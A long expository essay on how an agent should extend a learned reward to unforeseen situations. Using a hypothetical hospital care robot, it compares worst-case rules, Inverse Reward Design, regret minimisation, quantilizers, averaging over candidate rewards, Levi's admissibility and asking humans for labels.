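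Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the strongest form of this view, that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality. Biologists use "Umwelt" for the world as it appears to a particular kind of animal, given its senses and needs. Other critics add that the networks learned mostly from photographs, text and code that people produced. Networks that share so much human material might well end up with similar concepts even if no concepts fit nature better than others.

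Whether a latent is natural depends on how the observations are divided up. This is true even of temperature, which is a natural latent over two cupfuls of gas but not over two single molecules. The temperature can be inferred very precisely from a cupful but not from one molecule, because molecules at the same temperature move at very different speeds. Similarly, the die's bias can be estimated from 500 rolls but not from one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that the two agents can agree on a division.

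The critics' point therefore gives us less reason to expect that the theorem's conditions will usually hold, though it doesn't refute the theorem. For someone stating a goal, it may not matter why the concepts converge. If a ward robot learned from nurses' notes, it would probably have a concept close to the nurses' idea of comfort, whether that came from the structure of the world or from the notes. The reason would matter once the robot began using its own instruments to model its patients molecule by molecule, because less and less of its knowledge would then come from the notes.

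## Conservatism: worst-case choice and staying near familiar situations

Simplicity and structural matching each select a single extension. An agent could instead leave the choice open and act cautiously, either by judging each action by the lowest value that any candidate extension assigns to the action, or by adding a preference for situations like those in its old model.

### The worst-case rule

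Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the agent chooses the action whose lowest value across the candidate set is highest. For the care robot, coaxing out a report (action A) has value 0 under r2 and r3, and sedation (action B) has value 0 under r1 and r3. The ordinary treatment (action C) has value 0.4 under all three rewards, so the robot chooses C.

The robot chooses C because it leads only to situations from the old model, where all extensions agree. This choice hardly depends on the figure of 0.4. If the treatment worked for only one patient in a hundred, it would be worth 0.01 under every extension, and the robot would still prefer it to A, even if everyone on the ward were nearly certain that r1 was right.

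The result also depends on including r3 among the candidates. With only r1 and r2, the robot could toss a coin between A and B, which is worth 0.5 under either reward and beats C. Under r3 the coin toss is worth 0, because neither A nor B ever produces both signs. Adding r3 therefore changes the robot's behavior from always producing mixed cases to never producing them.

### Inverse Reward Design

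*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied worst-case planning, which has a long history in AI, to gaps in a designer's reward. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function that works well on maps containing only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, to which her function assigns an arbitrary value because she never considered it.

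Their method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. A reward is a list of weights w on the features of a path. Alice writes the weights w̃, while the true weights are w\*. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the training map:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the paths a robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. Two sets of weights that differ only on lava assign the same reward to every path on a map without lava, so Alice's reward is no evidence for one over the other.

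A robot that maximises expected reward under this distribution may still enter the lava, because it is in effect planning with the average weights, and the average for lava may be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path that has the highest worst-case reward across the sample. They tried taking the worst case over whole paths and at each step separately. The step-by-step version was more reliable, because it doesn't require any single sampled reward function to penalise every dangerous terrain. It also guards against combinations of rewards that don't appear together in any one candidate.

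The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method ended up in lava less often than robots that took Alice's reward literally. In another test, which resembles the ward more closely, two sensors gave matching terrain readings throughout training, but some cells on the test map registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors, much as the care robot chooses C.

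In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell instead of a terrain label. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as a target.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the candidate set. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues ask the designer to compare rewards, and their method outperforms the original in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer wrote separately for several environments. *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design* updates the distribution as batches of test data arrive, and plans cautiously from it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward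 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the set of rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one. On the ward, this restriction would exclude none of r1, r2 and r3 if we measured correlation over the old record, where they are identical. Measuring it over the mixed cases would require knowing their true reward.

### Worst-case value and worst-case loss

A worst case can also mean the largest loss instead of the lowest value. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward compatible with the available feedback. For each one, they measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that reward, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The shortfalls on the ward are as follows.

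| Policy | Loss under r1 | Loss under r2 | Loss under r3 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The robot would now toss the coin, coaxing half its patients and sedating the other half. Every patient would end up in a situation the old reward never covered. C guarantees 0.4, but if r1 is right, the robot gives up 0.6 by choosing C.

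So "prepare for the worst" can lead to opposite policies for the same robot and the same three candidates. A hospital might care more about a guaranteed result or about missed opportunities, and we can't tell which from the old reward. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large to accept. In that case the agent needs more feedback, or its designers have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

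### The zero-point objection

Adding a constant to a reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it leaves Lazzati and Metelli's losses unchanged, but it can change the worst-case value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot choosing between two actions. If the designer shifts the features so that those of the second action are all zero, that action is worth 0 under every set of weights. If any candidate set of weights ranks the first action below the second, the first action's worst-case value is negative. The robot will therefore pick the second action in nearly every case where the candidates disagree. If the designer had set the first action's features to zero instead, the robot would have picked the first action. Where to put the zero is usually an arbitrary choice, so this looks like a serious failure of the wording test.

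The objection doesn't apply to extensions of a known reward. All three of the robot's candidates match the old reward on the old situations, and subtracting 10 from r1 alone would break that match. Subtracting 10 from all three wouldn't change the robot's choice.

It does apply if the designers infer the candidates by watching nurses. A nurse who maximises r1 behaves exactly like one who maximises r1 minus 10. If the designers include the second version in the candidate set, A is worth −9 under it, B −10 and C −9.6. These are the lowest values for all three actions, so the robot follows r1 and chooses A. Subtracting 10 from r2 instead makes it choose B.

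Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their rewards: the robot's initial state, its average feature counts in training, and a measure of how much reward was available on the map overall. The training average worked best in their tests. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

### When every extension is a candidate

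The circularity test is harder to pass. An extension can give a new situation any reward at all, so for every number N, some extension gives it −N. Suppose an action leads to a new situation with probability p, and otherwise to old situations worth v on average. Under that extension it is worth

(1 − p)v − pN,

which has no lower limit as N grows. An action that leads only to old situations has a fixed value. If all extensions are candidates, the agent will therefore always prefer the action that stays among old situations, even if it is a poor one and p is one in a billion. When every available action carries some risk of a new situation, none of them has a lowest value, and the rule can't choose between them.

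Worst-case choice gives useful advice only if someone limits the candidate set. Many methods do this by bounding the reward. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, keep it between 0 and 1. Suppose the ward acquires a treatment that leaves 95% of patients with both signs of comfort and 5% in a mixed state. If the lowest reward that any candidate gives a mixed state is −L, the treatment's worst-case value is 0.95 − 0.05L. The robot will prefer the treatment to C only if L is below 11. The old record contains no mixed states, so it provides no basis for choosing L.

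In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), an idealised agent has a prior over world models, each of which predicts rewards as well as observations. The agent considers only the most probable models, taking enough to cover a fraction β of its belief, and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A mentor, such as a person, can act in the agent's place. The agent is more likely to hand over control when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case.

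They prove a version of the never-enter result for this agent. Let E be any event that has not yet happened and that is not too hard to compute. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed counts against this model. If it is in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent avoids E or defers to its mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

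1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the doomsday model divided by w. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.999995.

The theorem applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so the agent would leave both a first cure and a first catastrophe to its mentor. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar circumstances. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time. In the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), which discusses the paper, Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident of its safety.

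Both methods therefore shift the problem to choosing the set of candidate rewards. Inverse Reward Design uses a prior over weighted sums of chosen features, and warns that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably none of the candidates would match the true reward. A prior that favors short programs again depends on the choice of programming language. Admitting more candidates when the stakes are higher would require knowing the stakes of entering a new situation, which the extensions disagree about.

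### A reward for familiar situations

The other kind of conservatism, staying near familiar situations, doesn't need a list of extensions. Armstrong worries about features that never varied in training. Suppose an AI learns to tell happy people from sad people and then has to produce happiness. All of its examples were human, so being human made no difference to the reward, and the AI might replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots.

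His remedy starts from the probability distribution Q in the old model, and defines a reward for being typical:

R_M(e) = log Q(e).

With natural logarithms, a situation with a probability of one in ten scores −2.3, and one with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8. A situation with probability zero would score minus infinity, so Armstrong suggests setting a floor. The agent then maximises the training reward plus α times this score, where α is a positive constant. (Another of his formulas multiplies the score by the gap between the reward and its maximum. As written, this removes the penalty wherever the reward is at its maximum, so robots that registered as perfectly happy would escape it.)

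Suppose the care robot uses r1, one patient in a thousand is a mixed case, and both kinds of mixed case are equally common. Half of the other patients have both signs of comfort and half have neither. A patient who reports comfort without being calm then scores −7.6, and an ordinary patient scores −0.69. The robot prefers C to A if α is above about 0.087, and A to C if α is below that. The record provides no basis for choosing α.

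A large α is also a problem because the score rewards typical situations, even bad ones. If nine in ten patients are in distress, distress scores −0.11 and comfort scores −2.3. With α equal to 1, a comfortable patient has a total value of 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 and a distressed one −0.11, so the robot would choose to leave patients in distress.

Armstrong expects the reward to be too restrictive. If the date is a feature, everything after training is unfamiliar. If all the people in the training data share some trait, the agent will penalise people without it. He suggests adding more examples, such as robots labelled as bad outcomes, so that the difference between people and robots affects the training reward directly. He would also let some features go beyond their range in training, or let features that occurred together in training vary separately. For instance, a medical AI trained on healthy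 people might treat digestion and brain activity as separate and concentrate on brain activity. These changes are sensible, but they depend on someone already knowing that the date doesn't matter and that brain activity matters more than digestion.

Armstrong had earlier proposed a less mathematical rule in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019). His example is a race of beings bred to want slavery. Once they exist, there may be little point in freeing them against their will, but we can still prefer never to create them. When the ideas that normally accompany a strong preference no longer occur together, as in this example, he would give the situation an automatic penalty, which other preferences can outweigh. He acknowledges that this builds in a status quo bias, which he considers prudent.

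A commenter gave a better reason for the penalty. An agent that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. If it badly overestimates the value of a strange situation, it will bring that situation about, whereas if it underestimates the value, it only misses an opportunity. So it should guess low when in doubt. This argument doesn't assume that any particular extension is correct, so it passes the circularity test. But it justifies penalizing uncertainty, not rarity. A patient admitted on 29 February is unusual, yet nobody is unsure how much that patient's comfort is worth. The commenter added that an agent that keeps a full probability distribution over its estimates wouldn't need a separate penalty.

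### Caution that rises when the reward splinters

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a fixed level of pessimism, set by β. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), also have a fixed setting. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people usually take, and picks at random from the best fraction q of them. With q at 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer based on their actions causes one at most once in 1,000. *When to use quantilization* explains that, given a fixed limit on how much more likely any action may become, quantilizing achieves the highest value of the stated goal. This justifies the method only for someone who has already chosen the limit and the base distribution.

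Armstrong objects that we have no principled way to set q or β. Performance might improve steadily as an agent optimises harder and then collapse at some unknown point. In his example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether it should press the button depends on whether the button launches the weapons or cancels a launch, which no general level of caution can determine.

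He proposes that an agent become more conservative the more its reward splinters, as measured by a number for how much the extensions differ. The care robot could then treat ordinary patients as well as it knows how, and hold back only when what a patient reports doesn't match how calm they are. By contrast, a quantilizer would choose somewhat randomly in both cases. Splintering is also a good time for the agent to ask someone for a label.

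This is an improvement because it connects caution to the problem that caution is meant to solve. It still needs a rule for how much caution each degree of splintering calls for. It also counts only natural extensions, because if every extension counted, then by Armstrong's own argument even one more perfect rube would splinter the reward. The alarm therefore depends on which extensions are simple to express in the agent's language. If r2 took a thousand symbols to write and r1 took one, the robot might coax reports out of its patients without detecting any ambiguity. A robot with no feature for bodily calm would not raise the alarm either. Holtman, who is otherwise enthusiastic about such measures, warned that anyone who expects them to catch every bad situation in advance will be disappointed.

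### What counts as familiar

Suppose the robot measures similarity by counting the features on which two patients differ. If the features are "report" and "calm", a patient who reports comfort without being calm is one step from a comfortable patient and one step from an uncomfortable one. If the features are "report" and "agree" (whether the report matches the patient's calmness), the same patient is one step from the comfortable patient and two from the uncomfortable one. If they are "calm" and "agree", the patient is two steps from the comfortable patient and one from the uncomfortable one.

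Using probabilities instead of counts avoids this problem, but a situation's probability depends on how finely the model divides situations. In the example above, comfortable patients with both signs were 999 times as common as those who reported comfort without calm. If the robot's model divided the comfortable patients into 999 equally likely types, say by room and time of admission, but kept the mixed case as one type, each of the 999 types would have the same score as the mixed case. Armstrong suggests grouping similar situations before computing the score, but that requires a standard of similarity.

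Another of his examples involves an agent fixed in one place, with a laser for moving objects. It earns points when black cubes end up in the lower right corner of its view, because a second agent collects them there. The agent then gains the ability to walk. It could return to its old position and carry on as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube moves to the lower right corner of its view. Both results may look equally familiar to the agent, but only the first gets cubes to the second agent.

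### When caution does harm

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Missing some gold may be acceptable, but on a ward the familiar situations include patients in distress, and an agent that keeps to what is familiar can leave them that way.

Suppose the ordinary treatment works for one patient in a thousand, and a new one puts every patient into a new condition. Of a thousand candidate extensions, 999 give that condition a reward of 1 and one gives it 0. Under the worst-case rule, the ordinary treatment scores 0.001 and the new one scores 0, so the agent chooses the ordinary treatment and leaves 999 patients in a thousand in distress. According to Cohen and Hutter, extreme caution also did more harm than good in 2003 tests of agents that always planned for the worst outcome.

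In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong criticises the worst-case rule for ignoring such trade-offs. He imagines a trillion trillion variables. Exactly one must stay positive, but the agent doesn't know which, so under the rule it treats all of them as essential. If one has already gone negative, the agent will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

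He allows that the rule might still be safer in practice, since people who try to write down all their trade-offs may reason themselves into worse choices. But he thinks anyone arguing for caution should explain what could go wrong and how bad it would be. An agent could then include that harm in a weighted average over the candidate rewards and compare it with the value lost by being cautious.

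## Averaging over the candidate extensions

An agent that averages gives each candidate extension a weight and picks the action with the highest weighted average value. Unlikely dangers then influence the choice without deciding it alone. An agent using the worst-case rule rejected the new treatment because one extension in a thousand gave it a value of 0. With equal weights, the treatment's average value is 0.999, so an agent that averages will use it.

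If the care robot gives r1 and r2 equal weight, coaxing out a report (A) and sedation (B) each score 0.5, while the ordinary treatment (C) scores 0.4, so the robot chooses A or B. If it adds r3 and weights all three equally, A and B drop to one third and the robot chooses C. If it also adds the reward that gives 1 for at least one sign, it goes back to choosing A or B.

| Candidates, equally weighted | A | B | C | Choice |
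|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A or B |
| r1, r2, r3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 | C |
| r1, r2, r3, at least one sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A or B |

All four rewards fit the old record perfectly, so the robot can't use the record to decide where to end its list of candidates or how to weight them. A's score is the total weight of the candidates that reward a report without calm.

The four candidate extensions cover every way of assigning 0 or 1 to the two mixed situations. Weighting them equally gives each mixed situation an average value of 0.5, whatever it involves, so the robot prefers either one to the ordinary treatment. Equal weights are less neutral than they might look, because the result depends on which values the designers allowed. If they had also allowed −1, the average would have been 0 and the robot would have chosen C.

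Armstrong's score, which favours short descriptions, could be used to weight the candidates unequally. Suppose each extra symbol halves a candidate's weight. In the vocabulary of "report" and "calm", r1 and r2 get 4/9 each and r3 gets 1/9, so A and B narrowly beat C. In the vocabulary of "report" and "agree", r1 gets two thirds of the weight and A wins easily. In the vocabulary of "calm" and "agree", B wins easily. The average therefore depends on the choice of vocabulary, which is also a problem for simplicity rules.

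Averaging the candidate extensions is itself a choice of extension, because the candidates agree on every old situation and the weights sum to 1, so the average also agrees with them there. A robot that gives half its weight to r1 and half to r2 acts exactly like one that is certain a patient with one sign is worth 0.5, unless the first robot can learn something that changes its weights.

### Measuring the conflict between candidates

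Armstrong uses a mixture to detect splintering. Write m(r) for the highest expected value that any policy can achieve under the reward r, and f(r) for the weight of r. The measure is

Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r).

The first term is the average value the agent could achieve if it always learned which reward was right before acting. The second is the highest value it can achieve by acting on the mixture. When the weights are probabilities, decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information.

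With equal weights on r1 and r2, the first term is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and the second is 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. This means an answer from the designers would be worth up to 0.5 per patient. With r3 included at equal weight, the first term is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8 and the second is 0.4, so the measure falls to 0.4.

The measure counts only conflicts that the agent can act on. If the robot could only give the ordinary treatment or leave the patient alone, the treatment would be the best action under every candidate and the measure would be 0. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that earns a reward whenever someone clicks "I'm happy" after talking to it. It notices that people who click also smile, so either the clicks or the smiles could explain its reward. These explanations don't conflict until it meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

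Armstrong suggests that the agent should conclude its reward has splintered once the measure passes some threshold. Under the symbol-counting weights, the measure is 0.49 when the vocabulary is "report" and "calm" but 0.23 when it is "report" and "agree". With a threshold of 0.3, the agent would conclude that its reward has splintered in the first case but not in the second, even though the ward and the three candidates are the same.

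### Putting the candidates on one scale

Averaging across moral theories faces a standard objection. Suppose one theory values happiness and another values keeping promises. If each theory determines its numbers only up to scale, there is no fact about how much happiness is worth one broken promise. Multiplying the second theory's numbers by a thousand makes it dominate nearly every decision, although its ranking of actions hasn't changed. Rewards inferred from behaviour have the same problem. A nurse who maximises r2 acts just like one who maximises 10 × r2, but if the robot averages r1 with 10 × r2, B scores 5 and A only 0.5.

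This objection largely does not apply to extensions of a known reward, because they all assign 1 to a comfortable patient and 0 to an uncomfortable one, and so share a zero and a unit.

The old reward is a reasonable anchor because r1 and r2 are two readings of one instruction, and its author gave comfort a single value without choosing between them. Comfort might still matter more under one candidate than the other, perhaps ten times as much if r2 is right.

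A common scale doesn't limit how large the new rewards can be. A candidate that gives 1,000 to a patient who reports comfort without being calm adds 10 to A's score even if its weight is one in a hundred. With infinitely many candidates, the average may not exist. For example, if the nth candidate gives such a patient a reward of 2ⁿ and has a weight of 1/2ⁿ, the weights sum to 1, but each candidate adds 1 to the average, so the total grows without limit. Giving more weight to candidates with short descriptions doesn't prevent this, because a short description can specify a huge reward, such as 10¹⁰⁰. Someone has to bound the rewards, as with the worst-case rule, or make the weights shrink fast enough.

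The anchor also has to hold when the model changes later. Dietrich's rule for utilities allows the scale to change from one model to the next. Any two models can still be put on a common scale, but this may not be possible with three, as in the following example of a ward, where each model includes only some of the possible benefits.

| Model | No benefit | Pain relief | Sleep | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
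| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | not listed |
| Second | 0 | 1 | not listed | 1 |
| Third | 0 | not listed | 2 | 1 |

The first and second models already assign the same value to pain relief, and the second and third assign the same value to walking. But sleep is worth 1 in the first model and 2 in the third. Halving the third model's values fixes this, but then walking is worth 0.5 in the third model and 1 in the second. No choice of scales makes the values match across all three models.

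To average a reward from the first model with one from the third, the robot could match them through sleep, or go by way of the second model and match them through pain relief and walking. The second route gives the third model's reward twice as much influence as the first.

This doesn't happen when every new model keeps the same two old situations with their old values, as strict agreement with the old reward requires. It can happen when discoveries split the old outcomes and the parts get new values, because the later models may then share too few outcomes with the first. The conflict would appear in a later model that contained all four outcomes unchanged, because no values for them could satisfy Dietrich's rule with respect to all three earlier models.

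### Rules that do without precise weights

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi describes a way to act when no single set of weights seems justified. The agent considers a set of permissible utility functions that includes every weighted mixture and rescaling of its members. An option is "E-admissible" if it is best under at least one permissible utility function, combined with a permissible probability function if probabilities are also in doubt. A rational agent may choose only among E-admissible options. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argues that a rational act need not be optimal, only admissible.

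When r1 and r2 are the only candidates, A is best if r1 has at least half the weight, and B is best if r2 does. C is never best, because A or B always scores at least 0.5. When r3 is also a candidate, C is best whenever neither r1 nor r2 has more than 0.4 of the weight, so all three actions are admissible.

This rule has two advantages over a single average. Multiplying r2 by 10 doesn't change which actions are admissible, because the set already contains every weighting. Adding a candidate can make more actions admissible but can't rule out any that were admissible before.

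But the rule often leaves several actions to choose from. Levi then allows further tests, such as "security", which compares worst cases. With three candidates, this test selects C. With only r1 and r2, Levi's first test has already eliminated C, even though C guarantees 0.4 while A and B guarantee nothing. Eliminating C makes sense if the robot can toss a coin between A and B, because the coin toss has a higher expected reward than C under either r1 or r2. The coin toss also passes Levi's first test, because nothing scores higher when the two rewards have equal weights.

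In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast E-admissibility with maximin and maximality as decision rules for sets of probabilities. Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative does better under every probability in the set. Applied to r1 and r2 instead, it allows C when there is no coin, because A does worse than C under r2 and B does worse than C under r1. Comparing actions two at a time misses the fact that one or the other of A and B always beats C.

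Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty without precise probabilities. Levi illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that red is more probable than black, and the second suggests the opposite. Levi considers both choices reasonable, because more than one probability for black is permissible.

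*Ambiguity under growing awareness* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applies this idea to discoveries. The decision maker begins with precise probabilities. After a discovery, the old states keep their relative likelihoods, but the new ones may be ambiguous. The decision maker then judges each action by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities.

A similar rule for rewards would use a range of weights. If r1's weight might be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest on r2, then A and B each score at least 0.45 and still beat C. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, their lowest score is 0.3 and C wins. The robot switches to C when the range extends more than 0.1 on either side of 0.5, and the old record doesn't determine how wide the range should be.

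*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains a simpler rule, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. The agent takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst values. If the best value has weight h, then A and B score h and C scores 0.4, so the robot's choice depends on whether h is above 0.4. Adding r3 doesn't change these scores, because it doesn't change any action's best or worst value.

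A smooth minimum takes every candidate into account but penalises low values more than an average does. One version gives an action with the value vᵢ under candidate i the score

−(1/k) log Σ wᵢ exp(−kvᵢ).

As k approaches 0, the smooth minimum approaches the weighted average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest value. With equal weights on r1 and r2, A's score falls from 0.44 when k is 0.5 to 0.38 when k is 1, and the robot switches to C when k reaches about 0.82. If all the rewards were a hundred times larger, k would have to be a hundred times smaller to give the same choices. Armstrong suggests using smooth minimums as an agent's initial form of caution and replacing them once the agent has learned more about what people value.

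This formula has the same form as economists' smooth ambiguity model, which uses a second-order belief, meaning a probability distribution over probability distributions. In *Second-Order Representations*, Evren (2024) treats that model as a special case of a broader theory in which an observer can recover a person's second-order belief from their choices. A hospital could reveal its weights in the same way by choosing between suitable gambles on mixed cases, but this ward's record contains no such choices.

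Minimax regret, Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the largest possible loss, selects C when the robot can't randomise. If the hospital then forbids coaxing, the best remaining action under r1 is C, worth 0.4, so sedation could lose at most 0.4, while C could still lose 0.6 under r2. The robot therefore switches to sedation, even though it wasn't using the option it lost. Averaging doesn't cause this switch, because the scores of sedation and C don't depend on whether coaxing is available.

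The next table gives the choices of all these rules when the robot can't toss a coin.

| Rule | With r1 and r2 | With r1, r2 and r3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | A or B | C |
| Levi's admissibility, then security | A or B | C |
| Lowest average, each weight uncertain by 0.2 | C | C |
| Hurwicz, half best and half worst | A or B | A or B |
| Smooth minimum, k = 1 | C | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C |

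### Weights when there is no right answer

Levi distinguishes two ways to read a set of probability functions, and the distinction also applies to rewards. On the "black box" reading, exactly one function is correct and the others are mistaken guesses at it. On the "permissibility" reading, several functions are acceptable and none is uniquely correct.

Suppose a hospital committee has decided how to treat mixed cases but the robot can't see the decision. The weights are then probabilities, the average is an ordinary expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms support maximising it. The robot may have poor evidence about the decision, but it knows what evidence would help, such as the committee's rulings on similar cases.

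If the committee never considered mixed cases, there may be no decision to discover. In that case, a weight of 0.5 on r1 doesn't represent a probability. Levi points out that refusing to name a precise number can reflect "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. Armstrong suggests that when people's preferences about how to extend their values give no clear answer, we might accept several extrapolations, use a conservative mixture of them, and accept that there is nothing more to learn. This approach may be prudent, but it doesn't determine which mixture to use.

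One argument for weighted sums doesn't assume there is a fact about which extension is correct. *A fungibility theorem* presents a result, which it credits to Armstrong, about an agent that has several values and can blend any two policies, for instance by tossing a weighted coin. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well by every value and better by at least one. The result is that every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights. To see why, each policy can be represented as a point with one coordinate per value. Blending makes the set of points convex, so a flat surface can touch the set at any undominated point without cutting through it, and the slope of that surface gives the weights.

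When r1, r2 and r3 are the values, A, B, C and the coin toss are all undominated, so each maximises some weighted sum. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. It also gives no reason to prefer averaging to caution, because C, the worst-case choice, maximises the equally weighted sum too.

Doody shows in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no decision theory can meet all of a handful of independently plausible constraints when the values of outcomes are incommensurable, so any rule here must violate at least one. To see how such constraints can conflict, suppose the robot has two buttons, one for coaxing and one for sedation, and a fair coin has decided which is which. The left button also brings the patient a softer pillow. Assume that neither a coaxed patient nor a sedated one is better off than the other, and that a pillow is too minor to change this.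 The left button offers the same chances as the right one plus a pillow, so the robot apparently ought to press it. But however the coin landed, the result of pressing left is no better than that of pressing right, which suggests that either button is permissible. If the pillow has any value at all, every weighting of r1 and r2 favours the left button, so averaging and Levi's rule both permit only that button, contrary to the second argument.

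London and Mohseni propose inquiring into the values themselves. They read Levi as treating such inquiry as a search for relative weights, and show that it can also change a value so that a conflict disappears. On the ward, someone who favoured r1 might notice that a report can be freely given or coaxed, and decide that only freely given reports count. Action A would then lose its support, whatever weight r1 had. But the robot can't make that decision by inspecting its list of candidates.

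Averaging can also favor an action that isn't the best under any candidate. Suppose the ordinary treatment improves and now works for 60% of patients. The best action is still coaxing under r1 and sedation under r2, but with equal weights the treatment scores 0.6 and the others 0.5. If one of the two rewards is correct and the robot doesn't know which, choosing the treatment is sensible hedging. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has may prescribe a drug that works fairly well against both, even though a better drug exists for each.

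If there is no fact to hedge against, the treatment is only second best under both permissible rewards. Levi's rule admits it only because he assumes that any mixture of permissible utility functions is also permissible. This assumption seems harmless for comfort, since a patient with one of the two signs might reasonably count as half comfortable. It seems less harmless if one candidate permits sedating patients without their consent and another forbids it absolutely. London and Mohseni observe that, in Kantian moral theories, people have a dignity that no price can express, so that trading it off is itself wrong. A robot that gave each candidate half the weight would be trading off consent in this way.

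## Deferring to human judgment

Someone at the hospital could tell the robot what a mixed case is worth. Simplicity, structural matching, caution and averaging all rely on information the robot already has, which fits r1, r2 and r3 equally well. An answer from the ward adds new information from people who care about the patients. Asking therefore does well on the relevance test, and it takes little effort if a few answers are enough.

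### Choosing what to ask

The candidate rewards differ only on the two mixed situations.

| Reward | Report without calm | Calm without report |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0 |
| r2 | 0 | 1 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one sign | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a nurse labels "report without calm" with a 0, intending to reject coaxing. This rules out r1 and the reward for at least one sign, but it doesn't separate r2 from r3, which disagree only about calm without a report. If the robot gives r2 and r3 equal weight and asks nothing more, sedation (B) scores 0.5 and the ordinary treatment (C) scores 0.4, so the nurse's label leads the robot to sedate its patients. A label for "calm without report" would have prevented this.

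The robot can choose its questions by comparing how well it expects to do with and without the answer. If r1, r2 and r3 have equal weight, its best action before asking is C, worth 0.4. If it asks about "report without calm", there is a one-in-three chance that the answer is 1. This leaves only r1, and coaxing (A) is then worth 1. Otherwise the answer is 0, and sedation is worth 0.5 on average. The robot therefore expects

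1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67,

which is a gain of 0.27 per patient. If the answer is 0, asking about "calm without report" as well raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.7. As with Armstrong's measure of splintering, a disagreement counts only if it affects what the robot does.

This method can find only disagreements between rewards already on the list. None of the four rewards depends on whether a patient gave the report freely, so the robot expects to gain nothing by asking about it, and somebody else would have to raise the subject.

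### Advice about features the agent lacks

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns about new features from an expert. In its barley-farming example, the agent observes conditions such as soil type each season, chooses a grain and a fertiliser, and receives a reward that depends on some of the results. One year the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide would protect the crop. The agent had no concept of fungus and didn't know it could apply fungicide. It has to add both to its model and work out how they affect everything else, including the reward.

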